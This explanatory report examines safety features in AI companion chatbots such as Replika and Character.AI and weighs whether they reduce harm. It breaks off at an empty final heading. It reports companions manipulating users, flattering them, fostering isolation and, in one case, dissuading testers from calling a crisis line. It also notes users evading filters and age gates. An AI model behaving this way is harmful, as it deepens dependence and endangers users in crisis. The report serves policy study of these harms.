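# Safety features in AI companion chatbots and whether they reduce harm

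## What companion chatbots are and what harm reduction would mean

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like replies and can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user across many conversations. Some users treat their chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and others treat it as a mentor or a character in a story they write with it. By early 2025, more than 100 such products were on the market, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Much of the research is on two of them, Replika and Character.AI.

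The San Francisco company Luka released Replika in November 2017. Luka's co-founder Eugenia Kuyda traces it to a chatbot she made from the text messages of a friend who had died. The free version is a "friend", and subscribers can turn it into a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. On Character.AI, which two former Google engineers opened to the public in September 2022, users browse characters that other people have written, from fictional heroes to romantic partners and therapists, or write their own by specifying a name, a personality and some rules of behaviour.

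The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The service is still running. If a Delaware court approves the sale, a buyer named Smirks and Pangs will take over the platform and keep it running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18, whom the company had already barred from open-ended chat, meaning conversation with a character without a fixed task, script or end.

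ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants, sold mainly for answering questions and getting work done, but people also grow attached to them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines AI companions as systems designed for sustained social and emotional interaction, but also points to users who deliberately steer a general assistant into a relationship. Any count of companion users therefore depends heavily on whether a companion is defined by what the company built or by how people use it.

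### How many people use them

Estimates of the share of American adults who use chatbots for companionship run from 4% to 16%. The higher figure comes from an AP-NORC poll that the Associated Press reported in July 2025, and *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Frances and Noorily, Psychiatric Times, 2026) repeats it as the share of adults who use AI companions. The lower figure comes from Nguyen and colleagues' summary of recent American surveys, which gives no survey dates. In that summary, 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% use them for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 16% use chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Someone who asks ChatGPT for advice after a quarrel with a sister would count among the 10% of adults but may well not count among the 4%.

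Even within one product, the measured share of people who use a chatbot for companionship depends heavily on how the question is worded. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. When asked to pick a main reason for using it, 11.8% chose companionship. When asked to describe their relationship with their most-used chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Of the participants who also donated their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. This last figure is the loosest measure, since a single conversation is enough to qualify and people who donate their chats may differ from people who don't. But the first two figures come from the same respondents, and the gap between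 them suggests that surveys which ask for a main purpose miss much of the companionship use.

User counts for whole platforms are no more reliable. In a January 2026 lawsuit against Character.AI, the Kentucky Attorney General said the company had over 20 million monthly active users and its website had over 180 million visitors a month. iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026), a Polish report on the bankruptcy, gives a figure of about 12 million users without citing a source. The two user counts may not measure the same thing, so they can't establish whether Character.AI lost users in between, though it may have. Replika passed 40 million users in 2025, but that number appears to include everyone who ever signed up.

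### How a product produces a reply

Suppose a user opens the app late at night and types that they have had a horrible day. What comes back depends on several components, and the language model is only one of them. The details vary between products, but the usual sequence is this:

1. The app puts together the text that the model will work from. It begins with the character instructions, a passage that lays down who the character is, how it talks and what it is to the user.
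2. To this the app adds stored memory, such as a sister's name or a job the user hates, often with a summary of earlier conversations, and then the latest messages.
3. The base model, which is the underlying language model, takes all of this text and generates a continuation: the character's next line. The model itself normally keeps nothing about the user from one reply to the next. The impression that the character remembers comes from the memory text that the app supplies each time.
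4. Filters check the user's message, the draft reply or both. A filter can block the draft, trigger a new one, or put the number of a crisis line on the screen.
5. Some hours later the app may send a notification, sometimes in the character's voice, to bring the user back.

The product layer is everything the company adds to the base model: character instructions, memory, notifications, filters, interface and pricing.

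A company can change one part without changing the others. According to 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*, Character.AI replaced several models that users liked with a set called Pipsqueak 2. It also added filters, age verification and a lot of advertising, all in the product layer. One user called the new model "lobotomized". A safety test of a base model therefore covers only part of what the user encounters, and a test of the whole app can become outdated as soon as the company replaces the model.

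Memory accounts for much of a companion chatbot's appeal and some of its danger. Frances and Noorily argue in Psychiatric Times that when a chatbot recalls a user's history and preferences, the interaction feels more like a relationship and emotional dependence deepens. Their article is a commentary, not a study, but the mechanism is plausible. If they are right, a company cannot remove memory to reduce dependence without also removing much of what users came for.

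### How companies earn money

Most companion apps are free to start using. Companies charge for extras such as voice calls and image generation, and in some apps a premium subscription unlocks sexually explicit conversation. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI Apps 2026 Report* (2026), revenue from companion apps reached $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times its early 2023 level, and has grown faster than the number of users.

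Character.AI nevertheless lost money. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported on the chief executive's account of the finances to the bankruptcy court, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the figures. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025. Its monthly revenue peaked at $2.8 million from subscriptions and $5.3 million from all sources. It introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but was still losing $8–9 million a month as of August 2026.

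Time spent brings in money under some of these arrangements and costs money under others. Longer sessions increase advertising income because users spend more time looking at the screen. A flat-rate subscriber pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, but every reply adds to the company's computing costs, and iMagazine notes that many Character.AI users pay no subscription at all. A subscription business needs users who care enough about the character to start paying and continue. eSafety warns that emotional attachment can also lead to excessive spending on "exclusive" features. Companies therefore probably profit more dependably from attachment than from extra hours of use, and a safety feature that loosened attachment would threaten a subscription business more than one that only shortened the longest sessions.

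### The harms at issue, and what users get

The harms fall into four groups. The most serious is the mishandled crisis, in which a user writes about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot continues the role-play, agrees, or gives dangerous advice. Several families have sued Character.AI over the death or injury of a child. Companion chatbots tend to agree with and affirm their users, which is usually pleasant but is dangerous in a crisis. Frances and Noorily list suicidal feelings, psychotic beliefs, and eating disorders among the things that such agreement can reinforce.

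Sexual or violent content shown to minors is a separate problem because the harm depends on the user's age. eSafety mentions characters such as "the naughty classmate" and notes that companion apps often have no way to enforce an age limit. Among the chat sessions that adults donated to Zhang and colleagues, 68.0% included romantic or intimate role-play and 30.7% included role-play with illicit or taboo scenarios. A company that wants to keep such material from children must either find out how old its users are or remove it for everyone.

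Relational harm comes from how the chatbot behaves as a partner or friend, for instance when it manipulates the user or encourages them to withdraw from other people. Nguyen and colleagues observe that one supportive reply may be appropriate, while a long run of replies that all favour staying away from other people can strengthen a harmful dependence. A filter that checks one message at a time will miss this pattern.

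Emotional overreliance means depending on a chatbot for emotional support so much that it damages the user's life or relationships. Signs include difficulty stopping, leaving important decisions to the chatbot, and putting it before human relationships. Frequent use or affection for the chatbot is not enough to qualify.

Nguyen and colleagues had coders read 114 transcripts from 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, after setting aside those that were pure storytelling. The coders found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of the transcripts. They found relational harm in 10.5%, under a wider definition that includes any adverse outcome arising within or through the relationship. The 63.2% includes transcripts in which users treated the chatbot as a genuine companion, which is what the apps are for. This was the most common behaviour on the list, appearing in four-fifths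 of the transcripts that showed any such behaviour. The behaviours were also concentrated in a few transcripts, with five containing 60.7% of all the user messages that the coders flagged. Nguyen and colleagues treat the behaviours as possible warning signs, not as proof of harm. Their sample included no minors, and the adults in it volunteered their chats, so it cannot give a rate for all users.

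Companion chatbots are available at any hour, and many users find it easier to confide in one than in a person who might judge them. Seeking emotional and social support was the most common theme in the sessions that Zhang and colleagues analysed, at 80.3%, and users with smaller social networks were somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. Frances and Noorily add that companions let people with social anxiety or autism practise conversation and may ease loneliness among homebound people. Some users credit a companion with easing their suicidal thoughts. A measure that takes away the product also removes these benefits, and the loss can itself cause harm. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

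### Harm reduction, prohibition and treatment

Harm reduction means making an activity less harmful rather than ending it. The term comes from public health, where the standard example is needle exchange. Sharing needles spreads HIV and hepatitis among people who inject drugs, so a needle exchange gives them sterile needles and takes back used ones. The aim is for fewer of them to fall ill, even though they continue to inject.

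Prohibition targets the activity by making the drug illegal to sell or possess, and its supporters look for a fall in use. Treatment addresses the person's dependence through counselling or medication, and succeeds when the person stops using the drug or regains control over their use. The approaches can coexist. For example, a worker at a needle exchange may well refer a client to a treatment clinic.

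Measures for companion chatbots include harm reduction, prohibition and treatment. A break reminder, a notice suggesting that the user stop for a while, is harm reduction because the user keeps the companion and the designers hope it will do less harm. Barring everyone under 18 from open-ended chat is prohibition for one age group. A therapist who helps a patient depend less on a chatbot is providing treatment. A crisis protocol, the steps a product takes when a user shows signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, is harm reduction that may also direct the user to treatment.

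The comparison with needle exchange is imperfect because a companion chatbot company designs and sells the product whose harm it is trying to reduce, while the people who run an exchange do not sell heroin. The company can therefore change the product itself, which an exchange cannot do, but it also has a financial reason not to change it too much.

The public health practice of judging programs by their results applies well to companion chatbots. A needle exchange's success is measured by the number of infections, because the number of needles it hands out shows only how busy it is. Similarly, a list of an app's safety features doesn't show what effect they have.

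### What the evidence must answer

For any safety feature there are three things to find out:

- Does the feature change what the chatbot says?
- Does that change what happens to users?
- Does total harm fall once users have reacted to the feature?

Some features, such as time limits and age checks, do not change the chatbot's replies. For these features, the first question is whether they change who talks to the chatbot or for how long.

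A companion chatbot might have a filter that replaces any reply about self-harm with the number of a crisis line. A tester can establish fairly quickly whether the number appears when it should, but this doesn't show whether the filter helps. One user may call the number, while another may feel rebuffed and say nothing the next time. Others will reword their messages to get past the filter or switch to an app without one, which is easy with so many apps on the market. Researchers call this switching displacement. If the users at greatest risk are the ones who leave, the filter could improve every figure for its own app while total harm stayed the same or rose.

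The questions get harder to answer in that order. Anyone with an account can check a chatbot's replies. Researchers have to follow users, often for months, to learn what happens to them. Estimating total harm requires data from several competing products at once and from people who no longer use any of them.

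## The safety features and how each is meant to work

A safety feature works by interrupting a chain of events that ends in harm. If the designers have misunderstood that chain, the feature can work as designed and still help nobody. For example, a filter on sexual content does nothing for an adult who has stopped seeing friends because the chatbot is easier company.

### Content and attachment

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, map chains of this sort from a cause, such as a company's wish to keep its subscribers, through a trait of the companion to a harm. They analyse four traits at length: relationships with no natural end, the risk that the product will be discontinued, high attachment anxiety, and a tendency to make users feel protective of the chatbot. They cover fourteen others briefly, including sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

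In the causal chain for attachment anxiety, a company trains its model to keep people chatting. The model learns needy behaviour, perhaps partly from the jealous lovers in its training text. It sends anxious messages or replies jealously when the user mentions a friend, and the user then sees less of that friend. The company could prevent this by training the model for a different goal or by blocking the anxious messages and jealous replies.

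These chains are hypotheses. Knox and colleagues collected the traits from real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, and did not test whether the traits cause the harms. Their broad definition of harm covers any user who is worse off than they would have been without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. A companion that improves someone's life can therefore still harm them, if a more responsibly designed one would have left them better off.

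The chains still help sort safety features. Some features act on content, meaning the words and images that reach the user. Others act on attachment, meaning the user's bond with the chatbot and the behaviour that strengthens or exploits it. A content filter could leave all four main traits in place, because none of them depends on a forbidden word or picture. A third kind of feature, age checks and parental controls, determines who gets which version of the product and who else knows about it.

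Content and attachment also affect each other. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), an analysis of 35,390 conversation excerpts, lists manipulation and control among the chatbots' harmful behaviours and suggests that harmful content may be more persuasive when it comes from a companion the user has bonded with. If so, reducing attachment would also weaken the effect of harmful content that gets past the filters.

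| Feature | Harm it targets | Step it should break | Acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Sexual or violent content, self-harm instructions | Harmful text or images reach the user | Content |
| Crisis protocol | Suicide and self-harm | A user in crisis has only the chatbot to talk to | Content, contact with other people |
| Limits on flattery, claimed feelings and pleas to stay | Relational harm, emotional overreliance | The chatbot's behaviour deepens dependence | Attachment |
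| Disclosure reminders | Emotional overreliance | The user comes to believe the chatbot is a person | Attachment |
| Break reminders and session limits | Emotional overreliance | Chatting displaces sleep, work or other people | Attachment |
| Limits on memory and notifications | Emotional overreliance | The chatbot seems to know the user and calls them back | Attachment |
| Age assurance | Harm to minors | A child gets the adult version | Access |
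| Parental controls and alerts | Harm to minors | Parents don't know what is happening | Access, contact with other people |
| Structured formats | Harm to minors | Free conversation leads to a bond or a harmful exchange | Content and attachment |

### Input and output filters

The simplest filters are blocklists, which look for particular words or phrases in the user's message (input) or the chatbot's draft reply (output). More capable filters use a guard model, which companies usually call a classifier. This is a separate model that reads the conversation and labels messages safe or unsafe. It typically gives each message a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before the filter blocks the message.

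Companies differ widely in how much they filter. In *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, the Australian regulator eSafety reports what four of them told it about their practices between July and September 2025. eSafety did not test their answers.

- Character.AI ran classifiers over users' messages and the chatbot's replies on all the relevant models, with stricter settings for under-18s. Outside the under-18 version it also used blocklists.
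- Chai passed messages that its classifiers flagged to a different model, which it had trained to say that the message was inappropriate. An outside partner hosted another of Chai's models and checked what users typed but not what came back.
- Nomi did not check users' messages for self-harm on half of its models, including its proprietary one. It said that a properly trained language model recognises distress without a separate tool.
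- Chub AI checked users' messages only for child sexual abuse material, and relied on a blocklist for any that was new. It did not check replies at all. Instead it chose models that it believed were less likely to produce adult content.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, admitted that some content had got through its filters, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious it was. A company can lower the score needed to block a message to catch more of this content, but it will then block more harmless messages too. Character.AI shows a warning about its rules whenever it filters a reply, so a user who typed something innocent may be reprimanded for what the model was about to write.

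Filters that check one message at a time are weakest against relational harm. They would miss a companion chatbot that says "Don't go yet, the evenings are so long without you" every night to a user who is avoiding their friends.

### Crisis protocols

A full crisis protocol has four steps for handling a message such as "I don't want to be alive any more", though many products have only some of them.

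1. Detect. Character.AI told eSafety that it compares users' messages with a list of terms related to suicide and self-harm. For under-18s it also ran a classifier over the chatbot's replies.
2. Respond. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the user's feelings and steer them towards help. In September 2025 it said it was also starting to send some conversations that show acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).
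3. Refer. ChatGPT gives American users the number of the 988 crisis line and British users that of Samaritans. Elsewhere it points to an online directory of helplines.
4. Escalate to a person. This may be a member of the company's staff, a relative or friend, or in extreme cases the emergency services.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes ChatGPT's version of the last step for adults, which is optional. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message, without chat details, saying that self-harm came up and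 encouraging them to check in.

The early warning gives the user a chance to speak to the contact first. But the feature works only for people who named a contact beforehand, and the loneliest users may have nobody to name.

Role-play can undermine a crisis referral. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls testing the platform's suicide-themed characters after the first lawsuit in late 2024. When the testers said they wanted help from people, a character called "Angel to Dead" responded as if offended and tried to talk them out of contacting a hotline. A company can instead put the crisis number in a panel outside the chat, though the character may still argue against using it in the next message.

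Safeguards can also weaken during a long conversation. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but may give an answer that violates its safety rules after many messages. People who talk to a companion for hours are therefore most exposed to this failure.

Companies and regulators sometimes disagree about whether a protocol exists. eSafety lists Chai among three companies that did not direct users to support after detecting self-harm. Chai told eSafety that its replacement model gave "resources and de-escalation for self-harm".

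### Why most alerts are false alarms

People in suicidal crisis make up a tiny share of a chatbot's users, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who are not in danger. If 1,500 of 1,000,000 users are at risk, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
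| At risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

About 12% of the alerts are correct (1,350 of 11,335). The detector wrongly flags only 1% of people who are not at risk, but there are 666 such people for every person who is at risk.

The proportion at risk in this example is realistic. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and it compared detecting these conversations to testing for a rare disease. The accuracy of real detectors is harder to establish. When eSafety asked the four companion companies for each tool's error rate, Chai answered only "high", "medium" or "low", and Chub AI had no figures.

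A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the people not at risk, instead of 1%, would be much more useful. There would be about 1,000 false alarms, and 57% of alerts would be right. But products usually check messages one at a time, and each message is another chance for a mistake. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, a user who sends a hundred harmless messages has a nearly 10% chance of setting off at least one alert.

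In the original example, there are 7.4 false alarms for every correct one. If each alert shows a message with a crisis hotline number, 9,985 people see a number they don't need. Most lose a few seconds. Some will find the message irritating, especially in the middle of a story, and a few will learn which words to avoid. The message is worth showing if its average benefit to a person at risk is more than 7.4 times its average harm to a person who isn't, which seems likely for a phone number.

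A mistake does much more harm when the safety feature alerts a parent. Telling parents that their child may be suicidal can reveal things the child has not told them, start a quarrel or, in a violent home, put the child in danger. Teenagers may also stop confiding in the chatbot. Canca, a researcher quoted by Northeastern Global News, questions whether any teenager would willingly use one that might report them to their parents. OpenAI accepts the risk of false alarms, arguing in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that alerting a parent, sometimes without real danger, is better than staying silent.

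OpenAI has people review each case before it contacts a parent. If reviewers in the example dismissed nine in ten false alarms and confirmed nine in ten correct ones, they would send 1,215 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so 55% would be correct. But the system would miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk, up from 150 without review. At ten minutes a case, reviewing all 11,335 alerts would take about 1,900 hours, or a week's work for 47 people. Character.AI told eSafety that it had 16 moderators in September 2025, including contractors.

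A company can also reduce false alarms by waiting for repeated signs of risk. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (updated October 2026) suggests that ChatGPT may do something like this. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts with linked parents, and no parent received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. The institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history and not on how serious a message is. If that is right, parents of a teenager who opens an account during a crisis could receive no alert.

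### When the user only hints, or tells a story

The example assumes that a person at risk says something a detector can recognise, but many will not. A user might ask how to find a new home for a dog, how to word a letter to a sister, and then how to close a bank account. Each request is ordinary, but if the user said a week earlier that they were a burden to everyone, the three together could indicate preparation for suicide.

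Detecting this requires the earlier messages, some of which may be in a different conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the company's remedy, safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern comes up. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses on suicide and self-harm improved by 39%.

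More context also gives a detector more to misread. The user with the dog may be emigrating.

Fiction causes a different problem, because sentiment analysis, which judges whether text is positive or negative, would constantly flag tragedies and horror stories. Chai told eSafety that it deliberately avoids the technique because it does not suit storytelling. Instead it uses what it calls intent classification, which tries to identify what the user wants from the conversation. This is a more sensible approach to stories, but the user's intent may not be clear from the text. A user who makes a knight beg for death may be enjoying a tragedy or describing their own feelings.

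The chatbot's messages can be just as ambiguous. According to Knox and colleagues, a Florida teenager killed himself shortly after a Character.AI companion asked him to "come home" to her. A sensible blocklist would not include that phrase, because it is usually harmless.

A chatbot could pause the story and ask the user directly how they are. This would settle some unclear cases, but it would also interrupt the story for every user the detector had flagged by mistake.

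### Limits on flattery, claimed feelings and pleas to stay

Companies can change a chatbot's behaviour by giving the model instructions or by training it. Nomi, for instance, told eSafety that it had given every companion a hidden instruction to reject encouragement of self-harm. Training alters the model itself, usually by rewarding replies that the company wants and penalising those it doesn't.

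Such training often aims only at content. In late 2024, Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers to steer them away from "sensitive or suggestive content", according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI's rules for teenagers now also cover attachment. The company added principles for under-18s to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Under the stricter rules in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

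OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to respond to emotional reliance in users of any age. In its sample conversation, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, explains that it should add to what other people give them, not replace it, and asks why talking to it feels easier or better. This training requires a standard for what a good reply is, but the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

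A company's other training may work against these limits. Knox and colleagues warn that training a model to increase engagement can make it more sycophantic, and that even careful ratings by professionals tend to reward flattery. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi told eSafety that they used customers' past conversations to further train their models. If the companies favour replies that kept people talking, they may reintroduce behaviour that their rules forbid.

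A character's personality can also conflict with safety instructions. Character.AI has hosted a character called "possessive boyfriend". A general instruction not to be possessive would contradict the reason the user chose that character, so the model would have to follow either the instruction or the character.

Users can still become attached to a chatbot that does not flatter them or plead with them to stay. Knox and colleagues treat unconditional amiability as a separate trait, because a chatbot can correct users' mistakes and refuse harmful requests while always remaining warm. They suggest that this constant warmth could make users less tolerant of friction with other people. Written rules also do not guarantee that a chatbot will behave as intended. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT still talks like a friend when teenagers treat it like a person.

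### Disclosure reminders, break reminders and session limits

A disclosure reminder is a repeated notice that the user is talking to an AI. It may be a permanent label above the chat, a message every few hours, or a line in the chatbot's own replies. The idea is that users will depend on the chatbot less if they remember it is an AI.

Many attached users already know that their companion is not human. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post by a Replika user who acknowledges that his companion is "a program, a machine", then worries about what will happen to her if he can no longer talk to her, and whether she will be alone. Reminding him that she is not human would not correct any mistaken belief. Such reminders make more sense for young children, or for users who are losing touch with reality, than for somebody like him. Experiments have tested how reminders affect users more generally.

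Break reminders are meant to give users a moment to stop, since a chatbot conversation has no natural end. Character.AI told eSafety that it notified under-18s once they had spent an hour on the service, and ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. Users can dismiss the reminder immediately, and a timer that measures single sessions will not go off for someone who opens the app forty times a day for five minutes each time.

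A session limit does not depend on the user's cooperation. Before Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, it capped their chat time at two hours a day and said it would lower the cap over the following weeks, according to Fortune (2025). ChatGPT lets parents block a teenager's access during quiet hours. Quiet hours at night protect sleep more directly than a daily cap, since a teenager could use the full two hours after midnight.

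Knox and colleagues point out that people can want something and want to stop wanting it, like a smoker who asks for a cigarette while trying to quit. A time limit that users choose supports the wish to stop, but one that the company imposes may only send them to another app. The company's limit can also cut someone off during a crisis unless the crisis protocol keeps working after time runs out.

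### Limits on memory and notifications

A companion chatbot can seem to know a user when it remembers details about their sister, their job or a bad week. Knox and colleagues say that a chatbot's recall could eventually become close to perfect, which would create an imbalance that no human friendship has. Products can limit memory by storing less, deleting what they store after a while, or letting someone turn memory off. For example, parents can turn it off on a teenager's linked ChatGPT account.

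Limiting a chatbot's memory weakens its crisis protocol, because without a record of last week's conversation the system cannot connect it with today's odd request. OpenAI's safety summaries partly avoid this problem because they are separate from the memory that makes the chatbot feel familiar. A companion company could likewise keep a short-lived safety note while forgetting personal details, such as the name of a user's sister.

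Removing an existing companion's memory may also be painful for users. Knox and colleagues observe that users can experience an update as the loss of the companion if it changes the character enough. Limiting memory from the start is therefore probably kinder than removing it after a year.

Notifications are easier to restrict, since a company can stop them altogether, send fewer, or ban only those written in the character's voice. "A new chapter is ready" and "I've waited all day, did I do something wrong?" both bring the user back, but only the second suggests that the user is responsible for the chatbot's feelings. Users who already open the app out of habit don't need a notification, so these restrictions probably help newer users more than the most attached ones.

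### Age assurance

Age assurance covers any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. It reduces harm only if the version for minors is safer than the one for adults, or if the product keeps minors out.

The weakest way to check age is to ask users how old they are. In the period that eSafety examined, all four companion companies relied on users' stated ages, app store ratings or both, and eSafety considered neither method robust. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* reports that testers easily got around age gates and Character.AI's safeguards for teenagers.

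Age prediction estimates a user's age largely from their behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT's model uses how old the account is, when the user is active, how their usage changes over time, and the age they have given. Character.AI relies more on how people use the companion. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that the company estimated age from the type of character a user chose, while Futurism's *Scratch That* describes a tool that analyses chats and connected accounts.

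Such a system will misclassify some adults as teenagers. OpenAI applies the teenage settings when it is unsure of a user's age, and lets adults appeal by sending a selfie or identity document to an outside company called Persona. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. Companion users may be particularly reluctant to prove who they are to a service that holds their most private conversations.

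Children who are mistaken for adults get the adult version. OpenAI says people who give an age between 13 and 17 automatically get ChatGPT for Teens. But the Youth AI Safety Institute found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version during many days of testing, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

Location checks have similar gaps, because a VPN can hide a user's location. Before Chub AI withdrew from Australia, it showed Australians who searched for some companions a message that the law restricted the content, followed by "Please use a VPN".

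### Parental controls and alerts

Parental controls let an adult change the product or see how a child uses it. In ChatGPT, a parent and teenager link their accounts, and either can send the invitation. Linking reduces graphic content and romantic or violent role-play, and the teenager cannot reverse this setting. The parent can also set quiet hours, switch off voice or memory, and receive alerts about possible self-harm. On Character.AI, parents can get reports on their child's activity and time on the platform, according to eSafety.

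A time report showing three hours of use a day may help a parent start a useful conversation about dependence, but it doesn't show whether the teenager is in crisis. An alert may reach the parent during a crisis, but a teenager who spends every evening with an affectionate companion and never mentions self-harm will not trigger one.

ChatGPT's parental controls depend on the teenager's consent. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) notes that teenagers can turn them off by unlinking their account, though OpenAI then notifies the parent. A teenager can avoid that notice by opening a second account or using a different app. The controls also depend on a parent who has time to set them up and whom the child can safely turn to, and children without such a parent may already be at greater risk.

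### Structured formats in place of open-ended chat

The most drastic feature is a ban on open-ended chat, which changes the product itself. Character.AI imposed this ban on under-18s but left them tools for making videos, stories and streams with its characters. One replacement, Stories, offers structured adventures in which the user chooses what happens next, according to Feedbagel's *Character.AI launches structured Stories feature for teens, restricts open-ended chats*.

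A structured format can address both content and attachment. If a story offers only a few choices at each point, the user cannot steer it into a sexual scene that is not among them, and the character has fewer chances to persuade the user to stay. The story can also end, which avoids the lack of natural endpoints that Knox and colleagues regard as harmful in itself.

Users who can only pick from set options can't confide in the character. Someone who came to talk about a horrible day may find no option that resembles it, and if there is nowhere to type, the product can't detect that they are in danger. Such users may go to a companion that still lets them talk.

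How the old relationship ends also matters. EMARKETER reports that under-18s could still read their earlier chats after the ban, but the character no longer answered. Knox and colleagues describe a gentler ending in the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet from the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected pet died, but some pets that were raised well grew up, found a partner and left. A company that has to end a companion could write a similar departure for it.

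## The dispute over whether the product can be made safe enough

People disagree about whether safety features, such as giving a suicidal user the number of a crisis line, can make a companion chatbot acceptable, who should have to prove that they do, and whether children should have access in the meantime. Hardly anyone objects to giving out the number itself.

### Bans, redesign and parental choice

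Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, tested companions with Stanford's Brainstorm lab in 2025 and concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. The lab's director, Nina Vasan, said companies "can build better" but that children should stay away "until there are stronger safeguards". James Steyer, who runs the nonprofit, objected that companies design companions to create attachment and dependency. A much better crisis protocol would partly meet Vasan's condition but would not address Steyer's objection.

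In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bernstein (2026) turns Vasan's condition into a legal proposal. Bernstein argues that the "bans" before American legislatures are really recalls, which take an unsafe product off the market until the manufacturer fixes it. Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion stays within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. A company could probably meet the last requirement only with a long trial involving teenagers, so a recall might work as a ban for years.

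Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects to the purpose of the product. In *Counterfeit Companionship*, Claypool (2026) calls AI companions unsafe and defective as substitutes for human relationships, especially for children. Companies gain from more users, longer sessions and more personal disclosures, so Claypool expects them to exploit their products' most harmful properties rather than fix them.

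The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns to change how companies design technology, also blames design. Carlton argues in *What Are AI Companion Chatbots?* that Character.AI prolongs conversations to collect data for training its models. But Carlton asks for safety by design and legal liability, which seems to assume that a companion can be safe.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes bans. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) also rejects age checks for all users, warning labels and legal time limits. Ambrose supports crisis referrals, parental controls, more research and a "child flag", which parents switch on once per device to tell apps that the user is underage. Ambrose mainly argues that parents should decide because a feature that harms one child may be valuable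 to another. A ban on minors also forces adults to prove their age.

Opponents of bans disagree about parental controls. The digital rights group EFF objects to a federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, because it would prescribe how families monitor teenagers' use of AI. Ambrose likes the bill's emphasis on parents but worries about its collection of children's chat logs, which could expose teenagers whose parents don't act in their best interests.

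Scarleteen, a sex education website for young people, strongly advises against using chatbots for any reason. But Scarleteen's *False Friends* also gives advice to readers who will use them anyway:

- Keep sessions short, because safeguards tend to break down after an hour or two.
- Check in user forums how the company handles complaints.
- Put off paying for a subscription, especially one that does not renew monthly.
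- Avoid companies with a history of privacy breaches.

Scarleteen's advice is closer to needle exchange than anything a chatbot company does, because Scarleteen does not sell the product. Users can also follow the advice without the company's cooperation. Its weakness is that keeping sessions short takes self-control, which a heavily attached user may lack.

### When attachment is what the company sells

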